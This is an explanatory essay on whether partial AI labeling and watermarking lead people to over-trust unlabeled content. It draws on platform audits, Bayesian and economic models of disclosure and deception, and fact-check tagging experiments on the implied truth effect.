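# Do Partial Watermarking and AI Labels Create False Trust in Unlabeled Content?

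## What are AI labels and watermarks, and what can a missing one mean?

Generative AI systems turn a short written request into text, pictures, sound or video, and much of their output passes for a person's work. AI companies, social media platforms and governments have responded with AI labels. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. Many labels are based on a mark, which is a machine-readable sign of AI origin that people notice only if software reads it and shows a label.

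Labels are already common. Over 29 days in October 2024, people saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). The EU has required companies to label AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). But a lot of AI content still reaches people without a label, in the same feeds as unlabeled ordinary photographs. How items come to be labeled partly determines whether those labels make people trust unlabeled items more than they should.

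### Four routes to a label

The simplest way to label AI content is for its creator to disclose it. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all tell users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Instagram is also testing an optional badge that lets creators disclose AI use for a whole account, on both their profile and posts, according to Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*. But the people who do the most harm with these tools are unlikely to disclose that they used them, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*.

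Provenance metadata is a record attached to a picture by the system that creates it, so it does not rely on the uploader to label the file. The record lists which tool made the file, when, and with what later edits, and the company signs it with a private cryptographic key. Software that holds the matching public certificate can then check that nobody has altered the record since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. According to C2PA's own explainer, the check can establish that the record is well formed and free from tampering, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It cannot establish that the information in the record is true.

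A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern across the pixels, too faint to see. In text, it can be a slight bias in word choice. The system uses a secret key to favor certain words over near-equivalents, and a detector with the same key counts how often those words appear. A couple of sentences contain too few word choices for this to work. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted to help companies comply with the law, therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each watermark generally needs its own detector, so software that detects one company's watermark will usually find nothing in another's output. For most images, audio and video, the Code calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, on the grounds that neither is enough alone.

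Forensic detection doesn't need a mark, because a classifier, usually a machine-learning model, looks for traces left by the generation process and returns a probability that the item came from AI. It could in principle identify AI content that the other methods miss, but detectors perform poorly on content from models that were not covered in their training. The *Code of Practice* leaves detectors optional because its drafters did not consider them mature enough. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no clear evidence that social media platforms use them.

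The public seems to think that labeling relies mainly on detection. When the same researchers asked 18 people in focus groups how labeling might work, at least ten named detection and at most five mentioned metadata, which several platforms already read. Someone who believes that a scanner checks every picture has good reason to assume an unlabeled one passed, but for the most part no such scanner exists.

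### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded high street. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company attaches signed C2PA metadata to the file and, since May 2026, also embeds SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The picture then has both marks but no label, unless the user asked for a visible one.

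Whether the image gets a label depends on where the user posts it. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit of five platforms, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, uploaded them, and checked which ones were labeled. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, traced many of the failures to generators and platforms not all using the same kind of metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA metadata, and it labeled everything from OpenAI. Instagram appeared to ignore C2PA and read a different metadata field, so the image of the flooded street could arrive there with its signed record intact and still show no label. Instagram did recognize some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Pinterest looked for both kinds of metadata but could parse only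 OpenAI's version of the C2PA record, not Google's.

Suppose a viewer then reposts the picture as a screenshot, which is a new file without the metadata. The watermark may well survive, but it leads to a label only if the next platform runs the matching detector. If the platform doesn't, a suspicious viewer can upload the picture to OpenAI's verification page. If the page finds a signal, the picture came from OpenAI's tools. If it finds none, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the signals can go missing. The page also doesn't cover other companies' output.

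### What a missing label can mean

So an item without a label has at least five possible histories:

- A person made it, and there was no AI origin to report.
- An AI system made it and added no mark. This is easy to arrange with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. It also happens by type of content: OpenAI began to extend its marks to text, and only in the EU, in October 2026.
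- The system added a mark and the mark got lost. OpenAI lists editing, file conversion, compression and cropping among the causes.
- The mark is still in the file, but the platform does not read it or does not show a label, as with the flooded street on Instagram.
- Nobody checked. The creator kept quiet and the platform relied on the creator, or the item traveled through a channel with no labeling system, such as a printed leaflet.

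These cases all look the same on screen. A platform could separate the first from the others if it had positive evidence that a human made the content. The C2PA standard allows for this, and camera makers and news organizations are adopting it to sign real photographs. But it is still normal for a photograph to have no such signature, and Wittenberg and colleagues suspected that people would be especially likely to misread missing AI labels where no parallel system verifies human-made content.

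### Authenticity and veracity

Even if a missing label did guarantee that a person took the picture, it would not follow that the post is true. Two judgments are in play. Authenticity is whether an item is what it appears to be, for example a photograph of an event that took place. Veracity is whether the claim it carries is true, however the item was made. The posts that Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed to survey participants cover all four combinations of image origin and truth:

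| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-made image** | A news photograph, with a post about an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | A real press photograph, with a caption claiming that an unknown species had appeared at Chernobyl |
| **AI image** | An AI picture, with the news that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | An AI picture, with a claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

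A perfect labeling system would label everything in the bottom row, whereas the falsehoods are in the right-hand column. Even a complete AI labeling scheme would leave the Chernobyl post unlabeled, because its photograph is real. Such posts are not unusual, and Wittenberg and colleagues warn that footage taken out of context, or misleadingly spliced with ordinary software, may do as much damage as a fully synthetic video. The survey's designers could not find enough true claims with AI pictures on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make the claims true.

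An AI label gives information about the origin of content, not about whether it is authentic or accurate. A viewer who sees no label may infer that no AI was used, then that the event shown happened, and then that the caption is right. Each of these inferences can fail separately. Even knowing that AI was used does not settle authenticity. If an algorithm removes some strangers from the background of a family photograph, the result is, for most purposes, still a photograph of that family. The *Code of Practice* states that disclosure is meant to inform people of artificial origin, not of trustworthiness.

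The distinction matters because the experiments asked participants different questions, and a result on one measure can't be substituted for a result on another. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked whether the events in a picture had occurred, which is close to authenticity. Höltervennhoff's team asked whether participants believed the claim in the post. In *It Works When It Works*, a pair of experiments on political images, participants judged provenance and veracity separately.

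### Coverage, spillover and false assurance

Coverage is the share of a given kind of content that carries a label when people see it. In the Indicator audit, Instagram labeled 15 of 105 AI items, a coverage of about 14%. LinkedIn reached 67%, labeling everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. These figures are for output from three large companies that have promised to mark it, and coverage of deliberately deceptive images could be far lower. Meta has labeled hundreds of millions of items, but its coverage can't be calculated from that total because the company did not publish how many AI items went unlabeled.

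Labels can change how people judge the items that carry them (the direct effect) and how they judge items without labels (spillover). If every item in an experiment's labeled group has a label, the experiment can show a large direct effect and make labeling look successful, but it can't measure spillover.

Spillover can be justified. If labels have removed many of the fakes from the unlabeled pile, the pile deserves somewhat more trust than before. Whether spillover is a mistake depends on trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a kind of item and how often that trust is warranted. False assurance is one kind of miscalibration, in which people trust an unlabeled item more than the missing label justifies. If nine in ten unlabeled pictures in a feed are authentic and viewers treat them all as authentic, their trust in the tenth is false assurance.

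Partial labeling may teach people to treat a missing label as evidence that content is authentic. Research on fact-checking has found a similar problem, the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false headlines can raise belief in false headlines without warnings. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether AI labels would produce an "implied un-manipulated effect". Wittenberg and colleagues gave the idea the name now in use, the implied authenticity effect, meaning a rise in the perceived authenticity of unlabeled items because other items have AI labels. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* extends the idea to veracity, since people might also take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true. One focus-group participant in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues praised labels because "you don't have to question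 yourself whether something is real". Labels are meant to provide that reassurance, but when coverage is low, it can lead people to trust AI-generated content that has no label.

Testing this requires two randomly assigned groups who judge the same unlabeled items, with only one group also seeing labels on other items. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this design, showing participants in the labeled groups six real photographs and six AI images, only three of which had labels. It would support the worry about false trust if the labeled groups rated the three unlabeled AI images as more authentic than the control group did, but not if their ratings were the same or lower. Higher ratings for the real photographs alone would be a good result, since those photographs are authentic.

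A rise in belief for both true and false items is harder to interpret. A measure called sensitivity, written d′, helps by separating a person's ability to tell true items from false ones from any general tendency to believe. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true items the person accepts, F is the share of false items they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.1. If labels elsewhere in the feed raise those figures to 90% and 57%, d′ is still about 1.1, so the person has become more trusting but no better at telling true from false. Whether the extra trust counts as false assurance depends on how many fakes the labels have removed from the unlabeled content. People scrolling through a feed have to guess that number, which an experimenter sets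 in advance.

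## How much should a missing label change what a reader believes?

Suppose a reader stops at a photograph with no label and wonders whether an AI system made it. The answer depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of AI items in the feed, *c* the coverage of those items, and *f* the share of human-made items that carry an AI label by mistake. An unlabeled item is either an AI item that the labels missed, and these make up a(1 − c) of the feed, or a human-made item with no mistaken label, and these make up (1 − a)(1 − f). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides the first amount by the total of the two:

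P(AI | no label) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

The rule is simpler in odds. Before the reader looks for a label, the odds that the item is AI-made are a to 1 − a. A missing label multiplies those odds by (1 − c)/(1 − f). The multiplier is 0.4 with 60% coverage and no mistaken labels, so the odds drop by more than half. It is 0.86 with the 14% coverage that Indicator's audit found on Instagram, so the reader's belief should hardly change.

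The multiplier is below 1 whenever AI items are more likely than human-made ones to get a label. Any labeling system that works better than chance meets that condition, so a missing label should always make AI origin somewhat less likely. It is therefore rational to trust unlabeled items somewhat more, at least about who or what made them.

Mistaken labels make little difference to this calculation. If 5% of human-made items were wrongly labeled as AI, the multiplier at 60% coverage would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42. These mistakes matter much more to the people whose work is mislabeled. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found 13 platforms that label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on human-made content.

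### The rational reader in Pennycook's model

The same reasoning applies to fact-checks. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models a Bayesian reader who sees one headline on a site that attaches warnings to false ones. The reader starts with three beliefs: how likely the headline is to be true, how likely it is that fact-checkers have checked it, and how likely they are to be wrong if they have. In the model, a warning always lowers the reader's belief in the headline and a missing warning always raises it, whatever the three starting probabilities are.

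Suppose the reader gives the headline a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that fact-checkers check one headline in five and err 5% of the time. A false headline then gets no warning with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.81. A true one gets no warning with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.99. A reader who sees no warning should therefore think the headline 55% likely to be true (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.81). David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, called the implied truth effect "actually perfectly rational" for this reason in an interview with MIT News.

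In the model, a missing tag no longer makes a headline more believable if fact-checkers tag true headlines as verified as well as tagging false ones, because an untagged headline is then one that nobody has checked. In the example, true and false headlines both go untagged with probability 0.8, so the reader still gives an untagged headline a 50% chance of being true.

These results hold only if fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. Otherwise, a missing warning would count against a headline. The remedy works completely only if fact-checkers are as likely to check true headlines as false ones. If they check dubious headlines first, a missing tag still counts slightly in a headline's favor.

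A more serious limitation is that the model takes the reader's estimate of how much gets checked as given. Someone who believes that fact-checkers reach 90% of headlines, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, will go from 50% to 87% confidence that a headline is true when they see no warning. If fact-checkers actually reach 20%, that confidence should rise only to 55%. A reader can therefore reason correctly and still trust the headline far too much, because applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't make the reader's assumptions accurate.

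The model also assumes that all falsehoods are checked at the same rate. That fits experiments like those of Pennycook and colleagues, in which false headlines were randomly chosen to get a warning and unflagged headlines gained some belief. In a real feed, the falsehoods that escape checking may be the worst ones. In the abstract of a 2019 version of their paper, Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect "the necessary consequence" of Bayesian updating, but the published abstract says more mildly that updating "can lead to" it. The milder wording is safer for AI labels, because readers usually care less about whether software made a picture than about whether the picture is deceptive, and labeling may remove very different shares of AI-made and deceptive pictures from the unlabeled pool.

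### A feed of 1,000 posts

A hypothetical feed shows how different the answers to those questions can be. It has 700 human-made posts, 250 harmless AI posts such as illustrations and jokes, and 50 deceptive AI posts such as fabricated news photographs. Labels appear on 60% of the harmless AI posts, 10% of the deceptive ones, and none of the human-made posts.

| | All posts | Labeled | Unlabeled | Share of whole feed | Share of unlabeled posts |
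|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 700 | 0 | 700 | 70% | 82.8% |
| Harmless AI | 250 | 150 | 100 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Deceptive AI | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 155 | 845 | 100% | 100% |

AI content makes up 30% of the feed but only 17.2% of the unlabeled posts (145 of 845), so a reader is right to take a missing label as a sign of human origin. But deceptive posts make up a slightly larger share of the unlabeled posts (5.3%) than of the whole feed (5%), because labeling removed 150 harmless posts from the unlabeled group and only five deceptive ones.

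The labeled posts are deceptive less often than the unlabeled ones, with only five of the 155, or 3.2%, being deceptive. A reader who treats "AI-generated" as a warning of deception would expect the opposite. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026), a paper on watermarking and disinformation, also argues against using AI origin as a proxy for deceit.

### When a missing label should raise suspicion

The example follows a general rule. Let *d* be the deceptive share of the feed, *c_d* the coverage of deceptive items, and *L* the labeled share of the whole feed, counting human-made items too. Then:

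P(deceptive | no label) = d × (1 − c_d) / (1 − L)

This is larger than d whenever c_d is smaller than L, so a missing label should raise a reader's suspicion of deception whenever labels cover a smaller share of deceptive items than of the whole feed. In the invented feed, labels cover 10% of deceptive posts and 15.5% of all posts. If the labels had caught eight of the 50 deceptive posts instead of five, the deceptive share of the unlabeled posts would have been just under 5%, and a missing label should have barely changed a reader's suspicion.

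Labeling more harmless AI content can increase the share of unlabeled posts that are deceptive. If platforms labeled all 250 harmless AI posts but still caught only five deceptive ones, 6% of the 745 remaining unlabeled posts would be deceptive. The number of unlabeled deceptive posts would still be 45, but a company could truthfully announce that the share of AI posts it labels had risen from 52% to 85%.

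Even if labels caught no deceptive posts, a missing label could multiply the chance of deception by at most 1/(1 − L), which is about 1.2 when labels cover 15.5% of a feed (L = 0.155). Good coverage could lower that chance by a much larger factor. If labels caught 45 of the 50 deceptive posts, only 0.6% of the unlabeled posts would be deceptive. So partial labeling poses little risk to a reader with accurate beliefs. At worst, they learn almost nothing about deception from a missing label and should judge the post much as they would have without any labels.

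### Where false assurance begins

Readers who overestimate how much AI content the labels catch will trust unlabeled posts too much. Suppose a reader knows that 30% of the feed is AI content and 5% is deceptive, but assumes that labels catch 90% of AI items of every kind. Out of 1,000 posts, they would expect 730 to be unlabeled, including 30 AI posts (4.1%), five of them deceptive (0.7%). The true shares are 17.2% and 5.3%, so the reader underestimates the risk of deception nearly eightfold.

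Correcting only one of this reader's two mistakes isn't enough. Suppose a platform published its average coverage, showing that labels reach 155 of the 300 AI posts, or about 52%. If the reader assumed the same rate for deceptive posts, they would expect about 24 of those to be unlabeled, or 2.9% of the unlabeled pile. That is still only a little over half the true share. The reader also needs to know that labels reach a smaller share of deceptive posts than of AI posts overall.

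They are unlikely to find that out by scrolling. At 90% coverage, a feed with 300 AI posts should have 270 labels. This one has 155, but only someone who already knew the number of AI posts would notice the shortfall. A reader who estimated the total from the labels would be misled further. Assuming that 155 was 90% of the total, they would conclude that the feed held about 172 AI posts and that only 17 of them were unlabeled, or 2% of all unlabeled posts.

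Laboratory games give some reason to expect people to be too trusting when a label is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender knew a quality score and could either report it truthfully to a receiver or keep quiet. In theory, the receiver should take silence to mean a low score, since a sender with a high score would want to report it. Senders tended to withhold bad scores, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who believe a fake picture online often never find out it was fake, so they don't get that feedback.

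Most people who post without an AI label have nothing to disclose, so a missing label in a feed is much weaker evidence than a sender's silence in the game. In a 2015 version of the study, Jin and colleagues found that receivers drew better conclusions when they knew how often senders disclosed at each level of quality. The equivalent for AI labels, which readers lack, would be the share of each kind of AI-generated content that carries a label, with deceptive items counted separately.

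Even a reader who knows the right coverage figures can wrongly take a missing AI label as a sign that a post is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues raised the possibility that people trust the platform to label every false claim, which would lead them to make this mistake. Suppose that 35 of the 700 human-made posts in the invented feed are real photographs with false captions, like the Chernobyl post. Accurate AI labels would cover none of them, and misleading posts would now make up 8.5% of the whole feed and 9.5% of the unlabeled part.

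Some people who build watermarks accept that this is a risk. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), a technical paper on marking images, warns in its ethics statement that watermarking may worsen misinformation by putting "undue emphasis" on content that goes undetected, content from unknown models, and authentic content out of context. Its developers still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

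### Why deceivers end up in the unlabeled pile

The invented feed's coverage rates, 60% for harmless AI posts and 10% for deceptive ones, were assumptions, but there is good theoretical reason to expect such a gap. A label matters little to someone posting an AI picture of a cat in a spacesuit, but it would defeat most of the purpose of passing off an AI picture as a photograph of a bombing, since that post only works if people think a camera took it.

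That difference in incentives also affects what a watermark has to withstand. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on how watermarks might help oversee generative AI, notes that a traditional watermark should be hard to forge because people use it to show that something is genuine. An AI watermark should be hard to remove because people use it to show the opposite. A deceiver who holds the file therefore has a strong reason to try to remove the mark.

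Avoiding a mark in the first place is even easier. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* reports the objection that partial adoption leaves out self-hosted models and providers that opt out. Honest users may turn to these too. *Position* (2025), a paper on why few companies watermark text, argues that users who fear having their writing labeled as AI-generated can switch to a provider without watermarks or run an open-source model locally, which puts the first company to adopt watermarking at a disadvantage.

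This strategic avoidance raises the share of deceptive posts among the unlabeled ones in the invented feed. If deceivers used the same tools as everybody else, labels would cover 60% of their posts too, leaving 20 deceptive posts among 820 unlabeled ones, or 2.4%. If instead five in every six deceptive posts came from tools that add no mark, labels would cover only 10% of deceptive posts, and the deceptive share of unlabeled posts would rise to 5.3% without any change in the detection technology.

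The choice of tool made little difference when hardly any company marked its output. It matters more now that large providers have begun marking theirs to comply with EU rules (InfoQ, *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*, 2026). Each provider that joins raises the labeled share of the feed. If deceivers switch to tools that don't mark their output, the labeled share of their own posts does not rise with it, and a missing label becomes a reason for suspicion.

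Some deceivers are lazy or in a hurry and will use whatever app is on their phone, even if it marks its output. Others may not know that it does. Deceptive items should still be marked less often than average, because other deceivers will deliberately avoid tools that add marks, but we can't infer from this how much less often.

### Formal models of hiding and lying

Economists have modeled parts of this problem. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, consider a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use. Each creator can make the content without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Creators differ in how much a label would hurt them. Let *s* be the share of its value that a post keeps once viewers see an AI label, and *v* the value of the post without one. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, which are the same for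 both ways of using AI, the two payoffs are:

- Disclose: s × v
- Hide: β(s × k × v − p) + (1 − β)v

Here β is the chance that the platform detects hidden AI use, k is a further discount (a number below 1) because viewers now distrust the creator, and p is a penalty. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. With no penalty, disclosure is then the creator's better choice only for posts that would keep at least 77% of their value under a label. Instagram's optional "AI creator" badge is close to the no-penalty case. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* criticizes the badge because creators get no reward for using it and no penalty for skipping it.

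When all three choices are in use, the creators a label would hurt least disclose their AI use, those in the middle hide it, and those it would hurt most avoid AI. A label would hurt deceivers most, but unlike the creators in the model, they can't always make the content by hand, because they can't photograph an event that never happened. Strategic avoidance of labels therefore still makes sense for them. Without the option of working by hand, hiding is the best choice for a post that a label would make worthless, unless the penalty is more than two-thirds of the post's value.

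Wu and colleagues keep the chance of detection the same for everyone, so nobody in their model gains by picking a different tool. Letting people choose a tool that is harder to detect would strengthen the case for hiding AI use. If an unmarked tool cut the chance of detection to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the post's value to make hiding unprofitable. The platform may not want a penalty that high, because in the model it earns a commission on hidden AI content and profits most from setting no penalty once that content is good enough.

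The model can't establish how much readers should trust unlabeled posts. Wu and colleagues assume that viewers take undetected AI content at face value and so draw no conclusion from a missing label, which amounts to assuming false assurance.

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, make the opposite assumption, that the reader knows exactly how often lies get flagged and adjusts perfectly. The sender wants the reader to believe a claim whether or not it is true, and the reader will act on it only if it is at least 50% likely to be true. Suppose the sender has 300 chances to make the claim, and it would be true in 100 of them. With no flags, the sender makes all 100 true claims and adds 100 lies, the most the reader will tolerate. If a platform flags a quarter of lies, the sender tells about 133, and 100 still get through. If it flags half, the sender lies on all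 200 remaining occasions, and again 100 get through. Neither rate of flagging leaves the reader better off, and flags begin to help only when they catch more than half the lies.

This reader is never falsely assured, because an unflagged claim is exactly as reliable as they think it is. But extra lying cancels the whole benefit of the flags. For AI labels, the lie would be presenting a generated picture as a photograph, and the flag would be the label. If real readers also overestimate how many fakes get labels, they could face more fakes and believe too many of them.

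The result depends on some strong assumptions. The sender commits in advance to a rate of lying, as if readers could learn its record over time. All lies are equally easy to flag, and a sender that is caught loses only the reader's belief in that claim. Min and Ederer show that the main result still holds with some false alarms and somewhat weaker commitment. But they also cite earlier work by Dziuda and Salas in which the sender makes no commitment and detection reduces lying.

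Other models suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the quality of detection. Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, study a sender who faces an error-prone lie detector. When the detector catches few lies, making it more accurate increases lying, through what they call a persuasive effect. When it already catches many, further improvement reduces lying. If AI labels work similarly, modest improvements in coverage could backfire when labels cover few deceptive items.

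*Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (2024) reaches a more hopeful result. It models users who decide how much misinformation to create and a platform that tags it. Under its assumptions about the platform's goals, the best policy is to tag as informatively as possible, which discourages users from creating misinformation even when detection makes errors. Much of the disagreement depends on whether deceivers have anything to lose. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a sender who minded being caught would face a trade-off that works largely against their result. An established news channel would mind a great deal, but someone who opens an account to spread one fake video can abandon it afterward.

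## Do warnings on some false headlines make the others more believable?

Psychologists have measured how readers treat a missing label, something economic models have to assume. They began with fact-checks because Facebook started putting "Disputed" tags on false news stories in December 2016, years before AI labels were common. Fact-checkers could never get to every false story, so it mattered how the tags would affect belief in the untagged ones.

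### Two experiments with tagged headlines

Pennycook and colleagues ran their first study in July and August 2017 with 5,271 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets and 12 were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the false headlines, chosen differently for different participants, carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The main question was "how accurate is the claim in the above headline?", with four possible answers from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

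On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). Untagged headlines were rated 0.011 higher (0.005 to 0.018) than the same headlines in the control group. Both effects are small. Neighboring answers on the scale are a third of a point apart, so the increase is equivalent to about one rating in 30 moving up one step, and the decrease to about one in 10 moving down one step. Ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for untagged true ones, and the two increases did not differ significantly. The researchers replaced the simpler analysis they had preregistered with one that allows for chance differences between headlines, but they report that the original gives equivalent results.

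Study 2, in February 2019, had 1,568 participants, all of whom had a social media account and said they might share political content. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines. Instead of the small tag, the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. This time participants said whether they would consider sharing each story on Facebook. The table gives the proportion of headlines they would consider sharing.

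| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, participants' willingness to share a stamped headline fell by almost half, and their willingness to share an unstamped false one rose by 6.4 percentage points. Both changes are much larger than in Study 1. The bigger stamp is probably part of the reason, but the question, the instructions and the type of participant also differed.

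Unstamped false headlines also gained more than true ones, which rose by only 3.6 points. If we count willingness to share as acceptance, sensitivity (d′) among the unstamped headlines fell from about 0.30 to 0.21. People became more willing to share unstamped headlines, and their sharing decisions separated true from false slightly less well. But people share things for reasons other than believing them, and Study 1 found no such difference when it asked about accuracy.

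Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. Participants were less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, whether true or false. This hurts honest publishers, since a true story that nobody has checked yet loses some of its audience. The result also needs to be replicated. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a study of claims about the Olympics, notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to what happens when fact-checkers confirm true statements.

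### Did participants know how the flags worked?

Participants in Study 1 read that they would see a series of headlines and that the researchers wanted to know whether they found the headlines accurate and would share them. The instructions did not explain how fact-checkers had picked headlines to check. The Study 2 instructions did, and participants learned what Snopes is and that it had checked 75% of the headlines. Those in the "FALSE"-only group also learned that an unstamped headline had either not been checked or been checked and found true.

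The effect persisted after participants heard this explanation, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat et al., 2026) cites that persistence as a feature of the implied truth effect. The explanation gave participants a good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, so the persistence need not mean they were clinging to a mistake. In the "FALSE"-only group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with half of the whole set. In Study 1, 12 of 18 (67%) were true. A reader who knew these numbers should have become much more confident in an unflagged headline, but the average rating in Study 1 rose by only about one point in 100.

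These experiments are therefore good evidence that warnings affect belief in unflagged headlines, but poor evidence that they create false assurance. People believed more of the unflagged false headlines, which is harmful, but they also believed more of the true ones, and nothing in the results suggests that they trusted unflagged headlines as a group more than was warranted. In both studies, the warnings did more good than harm. In Study 2, willingness to share a false story fell from 29.8% to about 21%, averaged over flagged and unflagged headlines.

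Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fact-checkers flag fewer than a third of false headlines, the small increase in belief and sharing across the many unflagged ones could outweigh the larger decrease for the flagged few. Based on their averages, the break-even point is about 21% for accuracy ratings in Study 1 and 32% for sharing in Study 2. Both figures assume that people would trust unflagged headlines just as much when flags are rare. The researchers note that the effect may shrink if people believe most headlines go unchecked, and they tested only cases where 50% or 75% of false headlines were flagged.

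They had other reasons to worry about real feeds. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that the company took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it, so a new falsehood circulated untagged while people formed their first impressions of it. Fact-checkers also mostly flagged outright fabrications, so a slanted account of a real event would stay unflagged and might seem more believable because of the flags on cruder stories.

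### Politics and age

The warnings worked better on false headlines that suited the participant's own politics. In Study 1, their effect was about twice as large for those headlines. We would expect the opposite if partisans resisted warnings about headlines they agreed with. The implied truth effect did not vary measurably in Study 1 with a participant's politics or with which side a headline favored. In Study 2, it was larger for Republicans judging true headlines that favored their side, but I would not rely on that result because it is one of more than 30 terms in the regression and did not appear in Study 1.

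There is less evidence on age. TheWrap's *Facebook and Fake News*, based on a 2017 interview with Rand about an early version of the research, reported a particular problem among Trump supporters and people aged 18 to 25. That version also included experiments on news outlets' logos, which Pennycook and colleagues later published separately. The final paper's main text gives no results by age, and in Study 1 the implied truth effect did not differ measurably between people who preferred Trump and those who preferred Clinton.

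### Could other studies have detected the effect?

Judging by the precision of Study 1, an experiment with 24 headlines per person would need roughly 3,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.011. It would also need a control group that sees no flags.

The best-known null result comes from *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment run in May 2017 with 2,994 people, also from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw six false headlines and three true ones, except for one group that saw no headlines. In the tagged groups, four of the six false headlines carried either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". The tags had sizable effects on belief in the headlines that carried them. Without a tag, 29% of participants accepted a false headline as at least somewhat accurate, compared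 with 19% for "Disputed" and 16% for "Rated false".

Ratings of untagged false headlines did not change significantly. The estimated gains were 0.02 and 0.04 on the study's scale of 1 to 4, and the effect in Pennycook's Study 1 comes to 0.03 on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues note the similarity and say their study lacked the precision to detect an effect that small. Their standard errors imply that the effect would have had to be three or four times as large for them to have a good chance of detecting it. The confidence intervals, −0.07 to 0.11 for "Disputed" and −0.05 to 0.16 for "Rated false", rule out a large implied truth effect but are consistent with a small one.

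Reviews can omit this caveat. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of interventions, reports that tags did not affect unlabeled headlines in one study and then describes the implied truth effect found in another. The two studies' estimates are nearly the same, but this summary makes their results seem to conflict.

Other experiments did not compare belief in untagged headlines with and without tags on other headlines. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, showed all 318 participants the same ten true headlines, ten tagged false ones and ten untagged false ones. They found no difference in belief between tagged and untagged falsehoods. Without a tag-free group, they could not tell whether the tags had changed belief in the untagged headlines. Each headline was also either tagged for everyone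 or untagged for everyone, so differences between the headlines could have hidden an effect. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* had a tag-free control group, but everyone else saw a "true" or "false" tag on all 36 headlines, so they had no untagged headlines to judge.

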